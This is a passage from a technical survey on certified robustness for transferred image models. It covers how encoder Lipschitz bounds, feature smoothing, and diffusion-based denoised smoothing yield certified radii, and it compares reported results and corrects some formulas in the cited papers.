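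A small certified radius can mean that the encoder is sensitive or that CROWN's bounds on it are loose, so these results do not establish that the adversarially trained encoders were nearly as fragile as the ordinary ones. Adversarial training does not optimize for weights that are easy to bound, whereas the penalty directly lowers an upper bound.

Qu and colleagues report that REaaS achieves larger average radii than smoothing through an ordinary service, 0.275 against 0.226 on SVHN. The two methods were compared using different encoders, with the ordinary service using the plain MoCo encoder. With that same encoder, certifying the parts separately gives an average radius of 0.011 on SVHN, about twenty times smaller than smoothing gives. On the other two datasets, it is eight to nine times smaller. The better encoder used in REaaS more than made up for this loss.

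With the improved encoder, the radius seems to be only slightly smaller when the encoder and classifier are handled separately. A customer with full access to the weights could run CROWN on the two together and get an average radius of 0.286 on SVHN, against 0.258 for the separate version. The figures are 0.157 and 0.138 on CIFAR-10, and 0.102 and 0.090 on STL10. The separate radius is 10 to 12 per cent smaller in these three cases. Under smoothing the gap is 5 to 9 per cent, though there the customer with full access also fine-tuned the encoder on noisy images.

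All these radii are small in absolute terms. SVHN images have 3,072 pixel values, so a perturbation of length 0.275 spread evenly over them changes each by about 1.3/255. The average radius was much smaller, 0.033, with an encoder pre-trained on STL10 and heads for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Changing a single pixel value by about 8/255 gives a perturbation of that length.

The penalty also reduces accuracy. Qu and colleagues found that a smaller λ gives higher accuracy on unperturbed images, but certified accuracy then falls faster as the radius grows. As λ increases, the average radius first rises and then falls.

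### The savings in queries and in computing time

REaaS needs two queries per test image. Smoothing through the ordinary service needs one query per noisy copy, which is 5,000 times as many queries with 10,000 copies and 50,000 times as many with 100,000. REaaS saves proportionally less computation, because each conversion runs bound propagation through the encoder up to 14 times. The server needed about 1 second per test image for REaaS and about 73 seconds for 100,000 ordinary queries. If the time grows in proportion to the number of copies, 10,000 copies would take about 7 seconds, so REaaS would be about seven times as fast.

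A customer of the ordinary service can also make fewer queries by taking fewer votes. The average radius on SVHN was 0.130 with 100 noisy copies and 0.186 with 1,000, both far above the 0.011 that REaaS obtained with the same plain encoder. Unless the provider has trained the encoder for certification, a customer who can make a few hundred queries per image is better off smoothing the whole classifier.

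The encoder in these experiments was tiny by current standards, with four convolutional layers, one fully connected layer and about 550,000 weights. It took 32-pixel images and produced 256 features. Larger encoders are harder to certify because CROWN's bounds loosen with depth and the search takes longer. Qu and colleagues give the worst-case time for a round of the search as proportional to T²M³, for an encoder with T layers and at most M units in a layer. Doubling the depth quadruples this time. Going from 32-pixel to 224-pixel images multiplies the units in a convolutional layer by 49, and so M³ by about 118,000. An implementation that exploits the regular structure of convolutions can be faster than this worst case, but modern encoders are also much deeper.

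### Why the parts give less than the whole

Consider an encoder with two features,

φ(x) = (5u·x, v·x),

where u and v are perpendicular patterns of length 1. The head ignores the first feature and takes the sign of the second, which is 0.5 for the image in question. Its feature-space radius is therefore 0.5. The encoder can magnify a change by 5, so the composition rule gives R = 0.1. But the magnified direction is u, and the head does not look at it. A perturbation has to change v·x by 0.5 to alter the label, and the shortest one that does so has length 0.5. Certifying the whole classifier would give the full 0.5, five times as much as the rule.

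The rule combines the encoder's worst direction with the head's worst direction, which may be unrelated. Neither the encoder's owner nor the head's owner knows the other's part, so each has to assume the worst case for it. When CROWN is applied to the whole classifier, it can bound the difference between two scores directly. Features that the head ignores then don't affect the bound, and changes that cancel in the scores can also cancel in the bound.

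REaaS loses a little more of the radius because it bounds each feature separately and then combines the bounds. In the example, a perturbation of length r can change the first feature by up to 5r and the second by up to r. So B(r) = √(25r² + r²), or about 5.1r, and the returned radius is 0.098 instead of 0.1. No single perturbation can produce both extremes, since one needs δ to point along u and the other along v. This loss can be much larger with 256 features. A feature-space radius also protects against feature vectors that no image near x could produce.

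*A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* examines how robust any head on a given encoder could be by looking for collisions. A collision occurs when two images from different classes, each perturbed by at most r, get the same feature vector from the encoder. Every head must then assign them the same label and misclassify at least one. Enough such pairs put an upper limit on the accuracy under attack of any classifier built on that encoder. The paper gives a formula for finding collisions in linear encoders and a search algorithm for piecewise-linear ones, such as ReLU networks. The composition rule provides a proven minimum robustness for one head, while a collision can show that a better head would not help.

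The benefits of accepting the smaller radius are mostly practical for the customer. Neither the provider's encoder weights nor the customer's head has to be shared. The customer can replace the head and recompute R_F without anyone analysing the encoder's weights again, and the same global L works for every head and task. B(r) does not depend on the head, so a provider could compute it once for an image and reuse it for many heads. However, the customer cannot check the provider's value of R and has to trust it.

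The conversion service also reveals information about the encoder, and Qu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use this information to copy it. They extended an existing attack that trains a copy on the encoder's outputs. Classifiers built on a copy from the original attack reached 62.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the attack also used the certified radii and twice as many queries, accuracy ranged from 59.4 to 63.4 per cent across four settings.

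### Encoders built to have a constant of 1

If the encoder's constant is 1 by construction, R equals R_F for every image and every task, so no conversion is needed. With a linear head, the customer can then compute the radius from the scores after one pass through the network.

LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, has up to two billion parameters, which shows that such networks can be large. Most of its weights are in orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. To combine information from different parts of the image, it shifts some of the features to neighbouring positions, which also preserves length. Its only nonlinearity between layers takes the absolute value of some of the features. It leaves out attention, the central operation of a Transformer, because there is no simple way to bound how much attention magnifies a change. Many of the encoders people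 now download use attention, so this design excludes them, and nobody can build this limit on magnification into an ordinary network afterwards without changing the function it computes.

In their reported experiments, Hu and colleagues train and certify each network on the same dataset, and they leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) use a different method to get a small global constant. Accurate methods for constraining L often require solving one optimisation problem that covers the entire network and grows with it. Ul Abdeen and colleagues break this problem into smaller constraints for each layer, and report competitive accuracy and much better Lipschitz bounds on datasets up to ImageNet. Neither result shows how large the radii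 would be after transfer, though a smaller L would benefit every head.

A constant of 1 does not ensure a useful radius on a new task. The encoder in the warbler example has a constant of exactly 1, and the typical willow warbler still gets a radius of only 0.05. A useful radius also requires large margins on the new task, which pre-training may not have provided.

The provider would also have to choose between accuracy and radius before knowing what customers need. Hu and colleagues trained two versions of their largest network on ImageNet. The one meant for a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, reached 57.0 per cent clean accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at that radius. The one meant for radius 1 reached 41.0 per cent clean accuracy. The second network would be a poor choice for a customer who cares about small perturbations, and the head cannot recover distinctions that the encoder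 has lost.

Full fine-tuning is harder for such a network than training a head, because an ordinary gradient step makes the matrices no longer orthogonal. LipNeXt's training procedure instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation. It approximates the rotation to save time, and replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the data. A customer who wanted to keep the constant at 1 would need this procedure or a similar one.

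Some evidence suggests that Lipschitz constraints suit transfer. *Evaluating the transferability of adversarial robustness to target domains* compares 11 ways of training on the source task, including adversarial and Lipschitz-constrained training, and three ways of retraining on the target. It concludes that robustness transfers well only if the training method secures it independently of the training data, and that retraining on the target makes little difference. A Lipschitz bound meets this condition because it holds for all inputs, whereas adversarial training covers only the neighbourhood of the training images. However, the study measured robustness with attacks, so it provides no certified radii. It also found the features more robust than the predictions, which would be expected if many target images lie close to the new classifier's decision boundary.

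For an existing encoder with no such constraint, one option that avoids retraining is to average its features over many noisy copies of the input, which limits how fast the averaged features can change as the input changes.

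## What changes when the encoder's features are smoothed?

Averaging an encoder's features over noisy copies of the input gives a known Lipschitz constant L without any analysis of the encoder's weights, so the composition rule R = R_F/L applies directly. However, each input then needs many passes through the encoder, and the averaged features may separate the classes less well.

### Voting on labels and averaging features

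Ordinary randomised smoothing counts predicted labels, but many systems built on pre-trained encoders have no output layer that predicts them. In few-shot learning, a model must recognise new classes from a few labelled examples, often one or five per class. A common method averages the feature vectors of each class's examples into a prototype and gives a new image the label of the nearest prototype. In image retrieval, the system compares a query's feature vector with those of the images in a large gallery and returns the closest image.

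Feature vectors have hundreds of real-valued entries, so two noisy copies of an image almost never give exactly the same vector, and there is no most common vector to return. A classifier can instead label each noisy copy by its nearest prototype and return the most common label. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers this classifier as it covers any other. But the resulting certificate applies to only one set of prototypes, whereas a guarantee on the features themselves can serve many tasks. The certificate also does not limit how much a similarity score can change, which matters if another program uses that score.

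The smoothed encoder is the mean of φ over the noise:

g(x) = E[φ(x + ε)], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The methods below first scale every feature vector φ(x) to length 1. The average of the noisy copies' features, g(x), then has length at most 1 and gets shorter as those features vary more in direction.

### Why the average cannot change quickly

Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022) prove in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* that the smoothed encoder g has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ.

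1. Write the average as an integral over noisy images y, so that g(x) = ∫ φ(y) p(y − x) dy, where p is the density of the noise. Now x appears only in p, which is smooth, so g has a derivative even where φ jumps.
2. Move x in some direction v of length 1. Differentiating p shows that g changes at the rate (1/σ²) E[φ(x + ε)(ε·v)].
3. The length of an average is at most the average of the lengths, and φ always has length 1. The rate is therefore at most (1/σ²) E|ε·v|.
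4. The number ε·v is the part of the noise that lies along v. It is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for every v, so its mean absolute value is σ√(2/π). Dividing by σ² gives √(2/π)/σ.

Step 4 removes the dependence on image size. A cruder proof would replace |ε·v| with the length of the whole noise vector, about 97 for a 224 by 224 colour image at σ = 0.25, and the constant would be about 1,550 instead of 3.2.

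The proof uses only the length of φ's output, so it covers any encoder, but the radius can still be tiny. If noise makes φ return unrelated vectors, their average is close to zero for every image, and g barely distinguishes the classes.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

For a nearest-prototype classifier, the feature-space radius R_F is the distance from g(x) to the closest point where another prototype becomes equally near. Let c₁ be the nearest prototype and c₂ a rival. For any feature vector z, the difference between the squared distances is

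‖c₂ − z‖² − ‖c₁ − z‖² = ‖c₂‖² − ‖c₁‖² − 2z·(c₂ − c₁).

The term ‖z‖² has cancelled, which leaves a linear function of z. The boundary is where this difference equals zero, so it is flat and at right angles to the line from c₁ to c₂. A step of length t from g(x) in the direction of c₂ − c₁ reduces the difference by 2t‖c₂ − c₁‖. The step that reduces it to zero has length

R_F = (‖c₂ − g(x)‖² − ‖c₁ − g(x)‖²) / (2‖c₂ − c₁‖).

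Suppose that σ = 1, that g(x) lies 0.5 from c₁ and 0.9 from c₂, and that the prototypes are 0.8 apart. Then R_F = (0.81 − 0.25)/1.6 = 0.35, and the certified radius on the image is 0.35/0.80, or about 0.44.

The preprint by Pautov and colleagues has ‖c₂ − c₁‖² in the denominator, although the last step of its own proof gives the norm without the square. The unsquared norm is correct, because doubling all the feature vectors and prototypes must double the distance, and the squared version would leave it unchanged. In the example, the square would raise the radius from 0.44 to 0.55. The preprint's pseudocode also has the square. If the code used for the experiments does too, the reported radii are too large when the two prototypes are less than 1 apart and too small when they are further apart.

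Pautov and colleagues also apply the formula only to the two prototypes nearest to g(x), which can miss the nearest boundary. A third prototype in the example, 0.95 from g(x) and 1.4 from c₁, would be further from g(x) than c₂ is. But its boundary with c₁ would be only (0.9025 − 0.25)/2.8 = 0.23 from g(x), which would reduce the certified radius to 0.29. A valid calculation takes the smallest boundary distance over all rival prototypes, as for a linear head. The calculation also assumes that the prototypes stay fixed, so the certificate doesn't cover tampering with the labelled examples.

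### Estimating the distances by sampling

Like p_A in a vote, the distances have to be estimated from samples. The obvious estimate, the squared distance between a prototype c and the mean feature vector ĝ of n noisy copies, is too large on average. For example, if g(x) were equal to c, the true distance would be zero, but random error would still move ĝ away from c.

Pautov and colleagues instead compute two means, ĝ₁ and ĝ₂, from separate sets of noisy copies, and take the dot product

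(ĝ₁ − c)·(ĝ₂ − c).

The errors in the two means are independent and each averages to zero, so their product also averages to zero. The expected value of the dot product is therefore exactly ‖g(x) − c‖², and a confidence interval for that expected value is also a confidence interval for the squared distance.

The intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of the sampled values. The procedure starts with 1,000 noisy copies and increases the number until the interval for the nearest prototype lies entirely below all the others. If this has not happened by 500,000 copies, it abstains. Otherwise it repeats the search without the nearest prototype to find the runner-up, computes a lower confidence bound on R_F, and divides that bound by the Lipschitz constant.

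At α = 0.001, a single interval of this kind is about ±0.26 with 1,000 values and ±0.01 with 500,000. The squared distances in the example are 0.25 and 0.81, so 1,000 values would be just enough to separate them, but a near tie would need far more.

Pautov and colleagues put the chance of a false certificate at about (K + 1)α for K classes, or 0.6 per cent for five. This figure assumes the procedure checks the intervals only once, but it may check them many times before it stops, so the true error rate could be higher.

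### Few-shot experiments

Pautov and colleagues used a small encoder with four convolutional layers and 512 output features. During training, they added noise with σ = 1 to images with probability 0.3. They then certified 500 images per dataset at the same noise level, all from classes the encoder had not seen. CUB-200-2011 contains bird photographs, while miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS are few-shot versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-100. The table gives abstention rates at α = 0.001.

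| Dataset | Training classes | Test classes | Abstained, one example per class | Abstained, five examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 100 | 100 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| miniImageNet | 64 | 20 | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-FS | 64 | 20 | 2.2% | 3.4% |

Most images needed fewer than 10,000 noisy copies. On CUB-200-2011, certifying an image took about 0.04 seconds when the procedure started with 1,000 copies and 4.7 seconds when it started with 100,000.

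A low abstention rate means the nearest prototype was usually clear, but that prototype could still be wrong or the radius small. Pautov and colleagues report certified accuracy only as curves. They found that training on noisy images improved accuracy and robustness, and the smoothed models held up well against a 20-step gradient attack.

This is an easy kind of transfer because the new classes come from the same dataset as the old ones and the encoder was already trained with the noise. A public encoder trained on clean images would probably do worse.

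### Retrieving images from a gallery

*RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) uses the same averaged features for image retrieval. Let d be the distance from g(x) to the nearest gallery image of a wrong class, minus the distance to the nearest one of the right class. If the query's features move by t, the first distance can shrink and the second can grow by at most t each. The closest gallery image therefore still belongs to the right class as long as t < d/2, although it may be a different image.

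With distances of 0.5 and 0.9, this rule allows a movement of 0.2, whereas the prototype formula allowed 0.35. The rule ignores how far apart the gallery images are, which makes it simpler but gives a smaller radius.

Wu and colleagues also tighten the limit on how far the features can move:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ 2(2Φ(‖δ‖₂/(2σ)) − 1).

The Lipschitz constant gives a limit that rises in a straight line for ever. This one levels off at 2, which is the greatest possible distance between two vectors of length 1. It leads to the certified radius

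R = 2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + d/8).

The gain over the plain constant is small. Since d cannot exceed 2, the largest possible radius is 1.35σ, compared to 1.25σ with the constant.

Wu and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on 11,318 classes of product photographs, and tested it on 1,000 other classes. Fine-tuning on noisy images gave better certified results than fine-tuning on clean ones at every noise level tested. Certification used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and took about three minutes per image. With these settings, the allowance for sampling error reduces d by about 0.07; with 10,000 copies it would reduce d by about 0.21. As a result, about 4 per cent of samples are retrieved correctly but get no certificate with 100,000 copies, and about 14 per cent with 10,000.

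Averaging only works for outputs that can be added. Center Smoothing (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) also handles other outputs, as long as the distance between them can be measured. It returns the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the outputs for the noisy copies of the input, and bounds how far this centre can move.

### How much radius averaging gives up

When nearly all the noisy copies agree, a vote certifies a much larger radius than the Lipschitz constant of g does. Take two prototypes of length 1 that point in opposite directions, c₁ and −c₁, and suppose the encoder sends a share p of the noisy copies exactly to c₁ and the rest to −c₁. The average is g(x) = (2p − 1)c₁, which lies 2p − 1 from the boundary. Ignoring sampling error, the radii are:

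| Share p | Radius from the averaged features | Radius from a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
| 0.90 | 1.00σ | 1.28σ |
| 0.99 | 1.23σ | 2.33σ |

The Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which g can change anywhere, but here g can change that fast only where the copies are about evenly split. The formula for the vote accounts for this.

Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, recover the lost radius by measuring how similar the noisy features are to the clean ones. They use the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their score S is

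S = ½(1 + the average cosine between φ(x + ε) and φ(x)).

S lies between 0 and 1 and plays the part that p_A plays in a vote. As with the smoothed probability of a class, Φ⁻¹ of such an average has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ. From this they derive

cos(g(x + δ), φ(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) − 1,

provided the right-hand side is positive. If the clean image in the two-prototype example has the feature vector c₁, then S = p, and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), the same as for the vote. The bound compares the smoothed features of the attacked image with the original encoder's features of the clean image, so it suits a head trained on ordinary features.

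### Encoders for images and captions

Vision-language encoders place images and captions in a shared feature space, with an image close to a caption that describes it. Xia and colleagues smoothed three of these encoders (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP) with their weights frozen. At σ = 0.5, the average radius within which the cosine was certain to stay above 0.5 was 0.101 for CLIP, 0.134 for SigLIP 2 and 0.009 for EVA-CLIP. Adding a denoiser before the encoder and a small network after it to correct the features raised these radii to 0.455, 0.514 and 0.363.

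To certify a label, the bound on the cosine has to stay above a threshold set by the task's decision boundary, so a value of 0.5 has no special meaning. If the clean feature vector lies a distance m from that boundary, the threshold is √(1 − m²). The table compares this method with an ordinary vote on ImageNet photographs, at σ = 0.5 and with the same additions to each encoder.

| Encoder | Certified accuracy at 0.5, averaged features | Certified accuracy at 0.5, vote | Average certified radius, averaged features | Average certified radius, vote |
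|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.6% | 73.3% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | 81.3% | 80.9% | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| EVA-CLIP | 71.3% | 71.0% | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The two methods perform about equally well, so there is little reason to prefer averaging for plain classification. These accuracies are not comparable with results on all thousand ImageNet classes, because Xia and colleagues trained and tested on only 50. They mention a lower confidence bound for the vote but not for S. Without one, a radius based on S is an estimate, and no error rate α applies to it.

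Most of the improvement came from the denoiser. With CLIP, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 37.0 per cent without any additions, 42.9 per cent with the feature correction alone, 61.5 per cent with the denoiser alone, and 72.6 per cent with both.

The results were much weaker for finding the right caption for a photograph in MS COCO, a collection of captioned images. At σ = 0.25, SigLIP 2 ranked a correct caption first for 60.1 per cent of images after smoothing, but could certify this at radius 0.25 for only 20.6 per cent. For CLIP the figures were 45.2 and 10.8 per cent. Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to captions that resemble one another. If two captions have a cosine of 0.9, and the image has cosines of 0.30 and 0.25 with them, then m is about 0.11. The image then gets a certified radius only if its noisy copies have an average cosine with the clean image above the threshold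 of 0.994. A vote could certify more images, because it ignores feature changes that don't change the ranking, but Xia and colleagues do not report one for this task.

### Guaranteed features and unguaranteed answers

A multimodal language model passes an image's features to a language model, which writes the answer. Smoothing the encoder limits how far an attacker can turn the features, but the answer is guaranteed only if the language model is known to give the same answer for every feature vector within that limit. Showing this would require a value of R_F for the language model, which Xia and colleagues do not compute. They consider certifying the whole model resource-intensive and difficult, and test its answers with attacks instead.

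In these tests the attacker had full access to the encoder and the added networks, and could change every pixel value by up to 16/255. One attack cut the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open multimodal model, from 92.4 to 8.2 per cent on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Under the same attack, accuracy was 84.8 per cent with the smoothed encoder, and 55.4 and 67.4 per cent with two adversarially trained encoders.

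The certificates do not explain this success, so a stronger attack might still succeed. On a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of 16/255 to every value has a length of about 24, while the certified radii for the features of the three encoders averaged at most about 0.5. The tests also used only eight noisy copies per image to keep the model fast, which is far too few for a useful certificate.

According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certification suits the components that process images, but it is still difficult to certify how a model combines image and text, writes its answer and follows instructions. Another approach is to certify a simpler property of the answer. Xia and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Seferis and others that sorts generated answers into categories such as harmful and harmless and smooths that classification. The guarantee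 covers the answer's category, but the wording can still change.

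## What can a denoiser in front of a pre-trained classifier achieve?

A denoiser makes it possible to smooth a pre-trained classifier without changing its weights. To spare the classifier the noisy images it was never trained on, Salman and colleagues put a second network, D, in front of it to remove most of the noise, and called the method denoised smoothing. For a transferred model, the base classifier becomes

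F(x) = h(φ(D(x))).

The smoothing theorem applies to any classifier, including this F, so a poor denoiser shrinks the radius but cannot invalidate the certificate. One denoiser can also work with many classifiers, and a customer who trains a new head can keep the same denoiser.

### Training the denoiser with and without the classifier's gradients

The simplest way to train D is to add noise to clean images and minimize the mean squared pixel error between D's outputs and the originals. This requires no classifier, but the error weights every pixel equally, so D may blur a small detail that the classifier relies on.

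The stability loss instead penalises any difference between the classifier's predictions on the denoised image and on the clean one. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but training D this way requires access to them because gradients must pass back through the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that Salman and colleagues obtained better results with this loss. Someone who can only query the classifier through a cloud service can use the squared error, or apply the stability loss to a substitute classifier, though the resulting denoiser may not suit the real one.

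Salman and colleagues say they almost matched the noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues, but only with access to the classifier. That description is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet. In the tables of *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), denoised smoothing has 41 per cent certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, against 43 per cent for noise training. On ImageNet the figures are 33 and 49 per cent. Salman and colleagues also used their method to certify the answers of online vision services.

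### Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise from training images. Its training covers many noise levels, numbered by a step t. At step t the model sees

x_t = √ᾱ·x + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε, with ε drawn from N(0, I),

where ᾱ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The model shrinks the image as it adds noise, whereas smoothing adds noise and leaves the image at full strength. The two have to be matched. For σ = 0.5 on pixels from 0 to 1, the procedure is as follows.

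1. Convert the noise level. These diffusion models expect pixels from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so σ becomes 1.0.
2. Find the step. Multiplying the noisy image x + σε by √ᾱ gives √ᾱ·x + √ᾱ·σε. This has the same form as x_t if √ᾱ·σ = √(1 − ᾱ), or σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ. With σ = 1.0, ᾱ = 0.5.
3. Rescale the noisy image by √0.5, or about 0.71.
4. Remove the noise in one step. The model returns an estimate ε̂ of the noise, and solving the equation for x_t gives the denoised image x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ)·ε̂)/√ᾱ.
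5. Classify x̂, and count the result as one vote.

If 97.7 per cent of the votes agree, the formula gives a radius of 1.0 × 2 = 2 on the scale from −1 to 1, which must be halved to 1 for pixels from 0 to 1. Forgetting to halve it would double every certified radius and make many of the certificates false. Choosing the wrong step would leave noise in the image and lower p_A, but the certificates would still be valid.

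Carlini and colleagues also investigated why a diffusion model does better than a denoiser trained for the purpose. They trained several models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured how often an ordinary classifier recognised the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1 per cent with a model trained only on that noise level, 68.1 per cent with one trained on three levels, and 72.3 per cent with one trained on the full range. Training on other noise levels evidently helps, even though the certificate uses just one.

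### The results of 2022

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a public diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT-large, a Transformer of 305 million parameters and 88.6 per cent clean accuracy. They did not retrain either model. Certified accuracy on 1,000 test images was 71.1 per cent at radius 0.5 and 54.3 per cent at radius 1. The best earlier method had reached 57 per cent at radius 0.5. At radius 3, the certified accuracy of the combined models was only 13.1 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for the best network trained on noise.

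Much of the gain at small radii came from the classifier. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), Choi, Jeong and colleagues put the ImageNet diffusion model in front of a standard ResNet-50 and certified 49.2 per cent of images at radius 0.5 and 33.2 per cent at radius 1. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 48.6 and 37.0 per cent. So with the same architecture, the denoiser does about as well as noise training. Its advantage is that it works with stronger classifiers that nobody has trained on noisy images.

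The CIFAR-10 experiments are closer to transfer learning. One classifier was a Transformer (ViT) pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images. The other was a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Carlini and colleagues also fine-tuned both on denoised training images. The table gives certified accuracy at the best of three noise levels.

| Classifier | Fine-tuned on denoised images | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
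|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | No | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Wide-ResNet | Yes | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Pre-trained ViT | No | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Pre-trained ViT | Yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

Without fine-tuning on denoised images, the pre-trained model is ahead by five to seven points. Fine-tuning shrinks the lead to about two points at small radii and eliminates it at large ones. Pre-training seems to help partly by making the classifier less sensitive to the flaws of denoised images, which fine-tuning can also do.

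The diffusion model in all four rows had been trained on CIFAR-10 itself, so the denoiser, unlike the ViT, had not been transferred to a new task.

### Lost detail, invented content and covariate shift

A denoiser cannot recover information that the noise has destroyed. The one-step estimate approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it is blurry. At σ = 1.0, Carlini and colleagues found that the denoised images were mostly faithful to the originals but lacked fine detail. In a task like telling willow warblers from chiffchaffs, that detail may be all that separates the classes.

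Diffusion models normally generate an image over hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise after each. This gives sharper images than denoising in one step, but the sharp details are often invented, and classifiers recognised the one-step images more often. The fresh noise may be the cause, since a sampler that adds none did better than the one-step method. At σ = 1.0, that sampler raised accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8 to 53.8 per cent for the Wide-ResNet and from 50.8 to 54.0 per cent for the ViT. But it runs the diffusion model 35 times per vote, and Carlini and colleagues give no certified radii for it.

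One-step denoising can also introduce features of the wrong class when the noise is strong, and Carlini and colleagues suspect this explains the weak results at large radii.

Even a denoised image that still shows the right object differs from a clean one. Hedayatnia and colleagues make this precise by substituting the definition of x_t into the formula for x̂:

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂),

with σ on the model's pixel scale. The classifier receives the clean image plus the error in the noise estimate, multiplied by the noise level. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues call this a covariate shift, the usual term for inputs that are distributed differently from the training data.

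### Denoisers outside their training domain

A new task may have too few images to train a diffusion model, so the denoiser would have to come from another domain. Choi and colleagues come closest to testing this. They use no images from the target task and take their denoiser from DeepFloyd-IF, a public text-to-image model. Their classifier is CLIP, used zero-shot, meaning that it assigns each image to the class whose written description matches it best.

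Many text-to-image models work on a compressed version of the image, so they cannot directly remove noise from pixels. DeepFloyd-IF works on pixels, and Choi and colleagues use the part of it that enlarges small images. This part normally takes a noisy large image and an enlarged small one, but they use the same noisy image for both. Multiplying the second input's step number by 1.8, which labels that input as noisier than it is, raised the average certified radius on ImageNet from 0.200 to 0.367 at σ = 0.5.

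They then adapt the system using only the class names. They generate one picture per class with the text-to-image model and fine-tune first the denoiser and then CLIP on these pictures. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 29.6 per cent before adaptation to 31.8 per cent with the adapted denoiser and 34.2 per cent with both adapted.

The table compares ordinary photographs with three specialised datasets: CropDisease (diseased leaves), EuroSAT (satellite images) and ISIC (skin lesions). DTD, a set of textures, is one of the eight standard datasets. The last column is certified accuracy divided by the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy.

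| Target | Clean accuracy, smoothed classifier | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Share of correct images certified at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight standard datasets, average | 66.1% | 44.5% | 67% |
| DTD | 38.9% | 23.0% | 59% |
| ImageNet | 53.4% | 34.2% | 64% |
| CropDisease | 16.8% | 4.3% | 26% |
| EuroSAT | 39.0% | 11.0% | 28% |
| ISIC | 33.7% | 5.8% | 17% |

CLIP classifies the specialised datasets poorly even without noise, with clean accuracies of 20.9, 42.6 and 27.3 per cent. That explains some of the low certified accuracy, but the last column shows that even among images the smoothed classifier gets right, far fewer have a radius of 0.5. DTD and EuroSAT have almost the same clean accuracy, yet the share certified is twice as high on DTD.

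This is consistent with the denoiser handling satellite images and skin lesions badly, but it doesn't prove it. CLIP may also separate these classes by smaller margins, which would shrink the radii even with a perfect denoiser. (EuroSAT has only ten classes and DTD has 47, so the same accuracy is a poorer result on EuroSAT.) A proper test would put denoisers from different domains in front of the same classifier on the same specialised images. Choi and colleagues made that comparison only on ImageNet, where the unadapted text-to-image denoiser did almost as well as one trained on ImageNet, with 29.6 against 30.2 per cent at radius 0.5 and 17.6 against 19.8 per cent at radius 1. A general denoiser therefore seems good enough for everyday photographs, but its performance on medical or satellite images would need to be measured.

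A mismatched denoiser could also cause errors that cannot be detected from the radius. If it turned a faint lesion into healthy skin in nearly every noisy copy of an image, the vote would be almost unanimous and the wrong label would get a large radius.

### Fine-tuning on selected denoised images

If the owner can change the classifier, the natural remedy for covariate shift is to train it on denoised images. But some of those images no longer show the labelled object, and training on them teaches the classifier wrong labels. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces FT-CADIS, a method that tries to leave those images out. It handles each training image x with label y as follows.

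1. Make M noisy copies of x and denoise each in one step. M is 4 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for ImageNet.
2. Keep the denoised images that the current classifier labels y, and treat the rest as "hallucinated". If none is left, keep the one with the highest score for y, since otherwise training would hardly start.
3. Compute the ordinary classification loss on the images kept.
4. If all M images passed, search near each denoised image for a small change, usually of length at most 0.25, that moves the prediction as far as possible from the average prediction over the M images. The worst result gives a second, adversarial loss.
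5. Minimise the first loss plus λ times the second, with λ between 1 and 4.

The selection in step 2 is rough, since a denoised image can be misclassified when the object has vanished or when the classifier has not yet adapted to denoised images. Jang and colleagues therefore repeat the selection at every training step, so that excluded images can re-enter as the classifier improves. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, this raised the average certified radius to 0.783, from 0.626 with a single selection.

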